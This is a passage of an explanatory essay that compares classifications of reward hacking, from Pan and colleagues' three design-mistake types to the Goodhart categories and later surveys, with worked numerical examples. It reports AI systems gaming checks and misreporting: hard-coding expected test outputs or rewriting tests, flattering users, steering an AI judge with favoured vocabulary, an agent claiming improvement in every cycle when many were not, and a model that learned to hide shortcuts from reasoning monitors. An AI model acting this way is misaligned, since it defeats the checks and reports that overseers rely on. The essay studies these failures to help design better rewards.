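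How well a reward works can therefore depend heavily on how the agent trains, but the mistake in its formula can be described without knowing anything about the training. Pan and colleagues used three learning algorithms in four environments, so classifying rewards by their formulas had a practical advantage over classifying them by what the agents did. They don't mention this advantage, however, and the experiment by Booth and colleagues came too late to influence them.

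#### The mistake that the three types leave out

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the same task. Although the grid was tiny, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water. One participant gave 0.3 points for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stay by the water and drink forever.

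The participants' reasoning suggests how such mistakes arise. Most (83%) chose reward values by asking how good it was to be in each situation, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Almost all (97%) rewarded something other than the task itself, such as quenching thirst, although every available algorithm could learn without this help.

Reward shaping uses rewards to guide the agent's behaviour instead of measuring the outcome. Knox and colleagues were confident they had found it in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. One example is rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. Shaping can be safe if the designer follows certain mathematical rules, but few of the publications showed any sign that their designers had done so.

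Pan and colleagues' three types have no natural place for unsafe shaping, in which the designer rewards a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. The example of the bicycle circling its destination revealed the same gap. Researchers on reward design discuss this mistake so much that Pan and colleagues would hardly have left it out if they had drawn their list from that research. The field may have encouraged them to think about designers' mistakes, but they appear to have devised the three types themselves.

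This background doesn't explain why the experimenters left out Goodhart's law either, because Knox and colleagues also sort mistakes and still quote the law in their discussion of shaping. Knox continued to sort by what the designer did in a later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, which has separate parts on misalignment by shaping, by trial-and-error design and by discounting.

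Trial-and-error design means training an agent, watching what it does, adjusting the reward and repeating until the behaviour is satisfactory. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way, as did 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues. The results from 2022 suggest that this method can miss loopholes. Designers will catch only those that their trial agents find, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer, which would make it more capable by Pan and colleagues' measure.

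### Could it have been a matter of citation habits?

Researchers may hesitate to cite a forum post in a conference paper, which could explain why Garrabrant's 2017 post is missing. It hardly explains why Goodhart's law itself is missing, since mainstream machine learning papers quote the law freely. Skalse and colleagues discuss it in their paper on reward hacking, where they describe the 2022 experiments as purely empirical.

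Pan and colleagues might have left out Manheim and Garrabrant's article because it was a preprint, but they cited a 2019 preprint that Garrabrant co-wrote. Perhaps they ran short of space, as often happens with conference papers, but we have no way to check.

### Gao and colleagues' experiment with learned rewards

Custom does not seem to explain why machine learning researchers sorted by mistake, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked in the same field and did not. They discussed their results under the headings regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, in a paper that appeared in October 2022, nine months after the preprint by Pan and colleagues. All three worked at OpenAI, and Schulman had co-written both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Steinhardt.

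Because human judgments are expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold reward model and treated its score as the true reward in their experiment.

They used the gold model to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and recorded which answer in each pair scored higher, for a total of 100,000 comparisons. They set aside 10% for testing and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on some or all of the remaining 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

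They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy in two ways. When the proxy picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), as described in the previous section. When the proxy's score served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the curve was slightly different:

score = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n, the distance d has an exact formula, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from about 6 answers gives a d of 1, from about 150 gives 2, and from about 22,000 gives 3.

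Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = α/(2β), and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the second curve peaks at a score of about 1.8 when d is about 4.5, and returns to zero when d is about 12. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the second formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope would be infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000.

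### Reading the categories off a curve

The proxy's score rises roughly in a straight line as d increases. A numerical example shows how Gao and colleagues divide the gap between this line and the gold curve. Suppose the proxy's score is 1.5d, α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score is then only d − 0.2d².

| Number of answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | Lost because α is below 1.5 | Lost through β | Gold score |
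|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| About 150 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

In this invented case, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 22,000 is no better than the one with the highest out of 150, although its proxy score is 50% higher.

Gao and colleagues interpret the loss in the fourth column as regressional failure and most of the loss in the fifth as extremal failure. Extremal failure occurs because the proxy's predictions become less reliable as the answers differ more from those it was trained on.

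This interpretation fits well with the finding that larger reward models had a smaller β, as we would expect if they handled unfamiliar answers better. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α was enough for reward models of every size.

Causal failure is harder to locate on the curve. Gao and colleagues expected it to look much like regressional failure, so the loss in the fourth column could include both. Answer length, their example of a causal failure, can also produce an extremal failure if longer answers really are better in the training data, but only up to a point.

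They set adversarial failure aside, but warned that the curves could break down once models became capable of manipulating a proxy.

The division into columns is only approximate. Gao and colleagues could not fit a straight line satisfactorily to the proxy's scores, so the starting point of the calculation is uncertain. The regressional interpretation also assumes that the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward, which is not the case for a reward model that consistently overrates flattery, for example. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption in their version of Goodhart's law, and their result depends on how the errors and the goal are related.

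### Why didn't they use the three types?

Gao and colleagues had read the earlier paper, since they cite it for its phase transitions. But its categories of misweighting, ontological and scope errors would have been of little use to them, because their proxies were learned rather than written by hand. The differences between the proxy and the gold model were spread over millions of parameters, and nobody could have summarized them in a phrase like "speed instead of commute time".

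Gao and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, could calculate the true reward for any answer. Knowing the true reward was therefore not enough to make the mistakes in the 2022 classification easy to name. The true and proxy rewards also had to be formulas with parts that a person could recognise.

Gao and colleagues could control the size of the reward model, the amount of data it learned from, the size of the policy and the method of optimisation. They could measure a curve, and they wanted to explain its shape. Two of the forum's categories suited this purpose because they imply different shapes. Simple noise flattens the curve, while a proxy that fails on unfamiliar answers can bend it downwards.

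### Did larger policies do more damage?

The two experiments also gave different results on capability. In 2022 Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often exploited a faulty reward more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost no such difference. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance d for both, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The results were similar with a much larger proxy.

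These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues' larger policy was only five times the size of their smaller one, whereas Pan and colleagues' largest networks were 100 to 10,000 times the size of their smallest. Two sizes that close could easily lie on the same side of a threshold, and Gao and colleagues say a more careful study might find trends theirs missed.

The starting points also differed, since both of Gao and colleagues' policies were language models that could write competent answers before the optimisation began. In the traffic simulator, a small network may be unable to discover that it can hold cars on the ramp. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters can already write a long or flattering answer, so if the proxy scores such answers too highly, a larger model might be little better at exploiting it. Gao and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that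 a larger policy mainly gets better at modelling the human demonstrations it learned from.

Another difference is that Pan and colleagues compared finished agents, while Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from where they started. A larger policy could do no worse than a smaller one at each distance and still end up worse because it moved further. That did not happen in Gao and colleagues' experiment, since the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less far than the smaller one after the same number of training steps, but it could happen in other settings.

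### Two communities or two kinds of experiment?

Two papers are a small sample, and they differ in more than their rewards. Gao and colleagues might have used the Goodhart categories simply because they liked them. A third group, which shares some features with each, is a useful comparison.

Karwowski and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, studied reinforcement learning with a known true reward, but they explicitly approached reward hacking through Goodhart's law. They generated their reward functions at random, so there was no designer whose mistake they could name. They could set the angle between the proxy and the true reward precisely, and they organised their results by that angle. They cited Manheim and Garrabrant and described Pan and colleagues' proxies as manually constructed, but used neither group's classification to sort their results.

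In all three cases the researchers sorted by something they could set beforehand or measure afterwards. The forum's original categories also suit their setting. Garrabrant's examples included basketball players, caviar and rockets to Mars, and most of them involve no reward function. The examples shared no formula in which to look for mistakes, but each had a proxy that somebody selected for or tried to raise. Garrabrant was also not running an experiment, so the categories could include mechanisms that would be hard to isolate in one.

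The evidence therefore favours a practical explanation over a cultural one. Pan and colleagues could write down each mistake before training began and compare it with an exact true reward, and the Goodhart categories would have separated their nine cases badly. This does not prove why they chose their classification, and they may have given the matter little thought. But a fixed divide between machine learning and the forum would not explain why OpenAI researchers adopted the forum's categories in the same year, or why Steinhardt was publishing in both places. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* later combined the two vocabularies, discussing reward misspecification and Goodhart's law in a single section under a heading that names both.

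## Are the three types still used, and do they fit language models?

Researchers still cite the 2022 paper, but few seem to use its names for the three types. Later authors tend to cite it for its experiments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites Pan and colleagues for a definition of misspecified rewards and for the finding that more capable agents exploit such rewards more. Other teams, including those of Laidlaw and Hatgis-Kessell, have reused the simulators. The introduction to the April 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites Pan and colleagues, along with two other papers, for the general point that training relies on proxies that match people's intentions imperfectly.

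Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, cite both older schemes in their study of AI agents that work for long periods and judge their own progress. They draw on Pan and colleagues for the effect of capability and the phase transitions, and on Manheim and Garrabrant for the idea that a proxy's failures are variants of Goodhart's law. They explain their own results by the information available to the evaluator, a factor that neither scheme includes.

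Papers that cite Manheim and Garrabrant don't necessarily use their four categories either. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) cites them only for analysing the problem through Goodhart's law.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) sorted designers' mistakes for language models ten months before Pan and colleagues published their three types. It defines a mistake more broadly, counting the environment and the training algorithm, along with the reward function, as part of what the designer specifies. The Riverraid bug would therefore count as a misspecification, although it fits none of the three types.

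### What do the newer classifications sort?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts hacks into four levels by what the model exploits. At the feature level, a model exaggerates surface traits that tend to earn high scores, such as length or politeness. At the representation level, it takes a shortcut that the evaluator can't tell from real work, such as guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning. At the evaluator level, it exploits the weaknesses of a particular judge, for example with text that manipulates an AI grader. At the environment level, it interferes with the tests, tools or logs that its grade depends on.

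According to the survey, models are likely to move up these levels as they become more capable. *Embedded Agency* put the Goodhart categories in a similar order, and the two lists overlap at the top, since manipulating a judge resembles adversarial failure. But the level doesn't show which Goodhart mechanism or design mistake is involved. A model that pads its answers is working at the feature level whether the failure is causal (padding never helped readers) or extremal (padding helped them up to a point), and whether the reward has a wrong weight or a wrong measure.

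The boundaries between the levels are also unclear. The survey puts gaming a benchmark at the representation level but hard-coding expected test results into a program at the environment level, even though the program doesn't change the tests.

Two other papers from 2026 sort by different principles. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* sorts by what the optimisation changes: the model's parameters, the choice among several of its answers, or the prompt. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts errors in a reward by their effect on training. A harmful error causes reward hacking or makes the true reward rise more slowly, a benign error makes almost no difference, and a beneficial error makes the true reward rise faster. For example, an error in the reward for answers that the model almost never writes would probably be benign.

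| Classification | Sorts by | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The designer's mistake | Misweighting, ontological, scope |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | How the proxy and the goal come apart | Regressional, extremal, causal, adversarial |
| *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* | What the model exploits | Features, representations, evaluator, environment |
| *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* | What the optimisation changes | Weights, selection, prompts |
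| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | The effect on training | Harmful, benign, beneficial |

A developer can use only the first of the five to identify which part of a reward to rewrite. It would be worth using again if it fits the faults that developers of language models encounter.

Some of the best-known cases involve no training reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates hacking a reward in training from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task given in the prompt. To apply the three types to task gaming, we have to treat the check on the finished work as if it were the proxy reward.

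### Answers that grow longer

Reward models typically learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. People tend to choose the longer answer, partly because complex answers are hard to judge and longer ones look more thorough. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that answers grew steadily longer during training, as models added repetition and empty phrases, and that length explained a large part of the measured improvement. Zheng and colleagues later found the same bias in models that grade each step of an argument. These models scored longer steps higher even when the logic was the same.

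The survey says that the reward model weights the different qualities of an answer imperfectly, which suggests misweighting. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a formula that makes this reading precise. It treats the learned reward as a blend:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable the answer truly is, s is some spurious quality, and α is the share of the reward r that depends on q. After training, the model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add to 1. λ sets how strongly training penalises changes from the original model, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

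Suppose that s is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, that the short answer is better (a q of 0.8 against 0.6), and that the original model writes each half the time. If α is 0.8, the short answer gets a reward of 0.64 and the long one 0.68. The trained model then writes the long answer 60% of the time with a λ of 0.1, and 88% of the time with a λ of 0.02. Average acceptability falls from 0.70 before training to 0.68 with the larger λ and 0.62 with the smaller. If α is 0.9 instead, the short answer gets the higher reward and training improves the model. Training does harm only when α is below about 0.83, so this error has a threshold, as the wrong weight on comfort did in the bus example.

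However, if a reader wants a thorough answer and doesn't value length for its own sake, length is only a proxy for thoroughness, and rewarding it is an ontological error. The rule that Pan and colleagues seem to have followed leads to the same label, because the proxy contains a quantity that the true reward lacks, just as the Riverraid proxy contains a penalty for shooting. Misweighting fits better if readers do value detail and the reward model gives it too much weight. The right label therefore depends on what readers want, which varies from reader to reader.

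### Code that passes the visible tests

Developers can also train a model to write code by running its programs on tests and rewarding it for each test passed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that agents trained or graded this way sometimes write the expected outputs directly into the program, or copy a reference solution, instead of solving the problem.

Suppose the task is to write a program that recognises leap years, and the visible tests are 1900, 2023 and 2024. One program counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, so it fails the test for 1900 and passes the other two. Another program counts only 2024 as a leap year and passes all three. Over the 400 years from 1801 to 2200, the first program classifies 397 years correctly and the second only 304.

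This is a scope error in almost the sense that Pan and colleagues intended. The tests are right to measure correct output, but they cover too few cases. Testing more cases, the natural repair for a scope error, also works here. If the developer adds hidden tests for 2028 and 2032, the first program passes four tests out of five and the second passes three. A formal proof that the program meets its specification would widen the scope to every possible input.

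Adding tests doesn't fix every fault in a test suite, though. If the tests check only the output, a model may write a program that is correct but far too slow. The reward then omits a desideratum, speed, and Pan and colleagues would probably call this an ontological error. An agent that can edit the test files may also rewrite each test so that it always passes, and then adding tests doesn't help.

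### Approval in place of correctness

Many rewards for language models measure whether a human or AI judge approves of the work. If the developer wants correct work, approval is a different quantity used to capture the same concept, so rewarding it looks like an ontological error.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case from a system in commercial use, where an AI judge checked whether a model's explanations of defects matched the expected reasoning. An automatic search for better prompts found one that made the model use vocabulary the judge scored highly. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision (the share of its reported defects that were real) did not change. Because the true reward stayed level, the case counts as reward hacking only under definitions that don't require the true reward to fall.

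Park and Choi measured the gap between approval and real improvement in a controlled test. Their agent made repeated changes in an open-ended task, and a program the agent could not reach simulated users to measure whether each change had helped. Park and Choi varied only who decided whether to keep a change: the agent, a strong AI judge that read the agent's work and its history, or an evaluator that could see the simulated users' response.

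The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the agent judged itself, it accepted every change, and later changes wiped out 19% of its best result. Of the changes the strong judge accepted, 44% had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the finished work itself showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge did not mistake stagnation for progress. This small pilot reported results for one agent, so the percentages may not carry over to other agents or tasks, but the contrast between the two tasks makes it unlikely that the judge was simply incompetent.

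The judge was given text about the product, which is a different quantity from the users' response. It did not measure that response anywhere, so this is not a scope error, even though Park and Choi blame the information available to the judge.

The ontological label is less certain when the judge is a person talking to the model. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and reward models learn this preference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a test of twelve language models by Pandey and colleagues, who treat flattery as a trade-off between truthfulness and pleasing the user. On that view, flattery is a case of misweighting, because the designer wants some of both and the reward has the balance wrong. Pandey and colleagues also found more flattery in larger models, apparently because they were better at inferring what the user believed. This resembles the effect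 of capability in the 2022 experiments.

### A penalty applied to the model's reasoning

In a case that Google reported in October 2026, two labels fit one mistake equally well. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model learned to mention shortcuts less but kept taking them.

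Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and its result was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the developers had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

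These figures measure different things. If the number of shortcuts had risen in line with the signs in the solutions, from 100 to 126, the silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46 and the open ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Open shortcuts would then have fallen by only 10%, while the related terms fell by 61%. The model may have written less about each shortcut, or stopped mentioning shortcuts that it considered and rejected.

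One can call the mistake ontological because the developers wanted fewer shortcuts but penalized a different quantity, talk about shortcuts. The penalty would apply to a model that wrote "I could hardcode this, but I won't" but not to one that hardcoded the answer without comment.

One can equally call it a scope error. On this reading, the penalty measured shortcuts only where the model had admitted to them. The admitted shortcuts are like the monitored highways in Pan and colleagues' example, and training pushed shortcuts into the cases the penalty didn't cover.

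The ontological label is better if the penalty punished a model for mentioning a shortcut it didn't take, and the scope label is better if it punished only real shortcuts that the reasoning had helped to expose. The large fall in hacking terms fits the ontological label slightly better, but the same fall would occur if the model had only learned to write less about its shortcuts. The error could also be classed as a missing desideratum, because Google also wants the reasoning to stay informative and the reward gave the model no credit for that.

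The incentive is the same whichever label one prefers. Suppose that an honest attempt at a task succeeds half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5, while a shortcut always earns 1. If a penalty of 0.8 applies to shortcuts that the model mentions, a mentioned shortcut earns only 0.2, less than honest work, but an unmentioned one still earns 1. The penalty works as intended only if the model cannot take the shortcut without writing about it, which is sometimes the case. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi summarises Google's tests of the finished model as showing that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does.

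The two labels suggest nearly the same repair, because both lead to examining the solution. Treating the problem as an ontological error means judging the solution instead of the reasoning, while treating it as a scope error means extending the penalty to silent shortcuts, which have to be detected in the solution. Google's policy, according to the passage that thezvi quotes, is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour. That policy protects the monitor, but it doesn't remove the reward for taking a shortcut.

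### Where the types stop working

A learned reward, like those Gao and colleagues studied, has no written list of desiderata. A developer can test a reward model and discover that it favours long answers, but this reveals one trait at a time, and the developer then decides whether to call that trait a weight or a measure.

There may also be no single true reward, because many people with different tastes supply the judgements. If half the raters want two sentences and half want two pages, any weight a single score puts on length will be wrong for some of them, whereas misweighting assumes that a right weight exists.

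Tampering also fits the three types badly. When an agent rewrites its tests, the original reward may have had the right weights, the right measure and enough cases, and the fault is that the agent had permission to edit the tests.

Some rewards treat a step towards the goal as a goal in itself. This mistake already fitted the three types poorly in reinforcement learning, and it also occurs in language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes agents that call a search tool because the task requires it, then ignore the results and guess the answer from what they already know. If the reward includes credit for searching, that credit is an example of this mistake. Marklund and colleagues, who analysed the mistake, prove that even a small reward of this kind can cause severe misalignment, so reducing the credit for searching may not be enough.

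### Rubrics and tests written by hand

But developers still write some rewards by hand. They write tests for code and, increasingly, rubrics for tasks without a definite answer. A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each, which an AI judge applies. It is close to the weighted sum that Pan and colleagues had in mind, with named parts that somebody chose.

Suppose a company trains a customer service model with a rubric that gives 5 points for a correct answer, 3 for politeness and 2 for citing a company policy. A correct but blunt answer without a citation earns 5 points, and so does a polite, wrong answer that cites a policy. A developer who checks the weights will see that correctness needs more than 5 points. The developer might do better still by awarding the other points only when the answer is correct. That changes how the parts combine, and none of the three types would lead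 a developer to it.

Checking for ontological errors means checking whether each criterion measures what it stands for. An answer can easily cite a policy without following it, so the rubric should score whether the answer complies with the policy. Checking for scope errors means checking which cases the rubric covers. If the judge reads only the first reply in each conversation, the model can promise a refund there and refuse it two messages later.

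A developer can make all three checks before training, without knowing which hack a model will find. The checks cover the rubric but not the judge that applies it. In the case where the pass rate rose to 80.0%, a sensible criterion could have failed because the judge scored familiar phrases as good reasoning. The developer has to test for that separately, for example by adding phrases the judge tends to reward to answers known to be wrong and seeing whether their scores rise.
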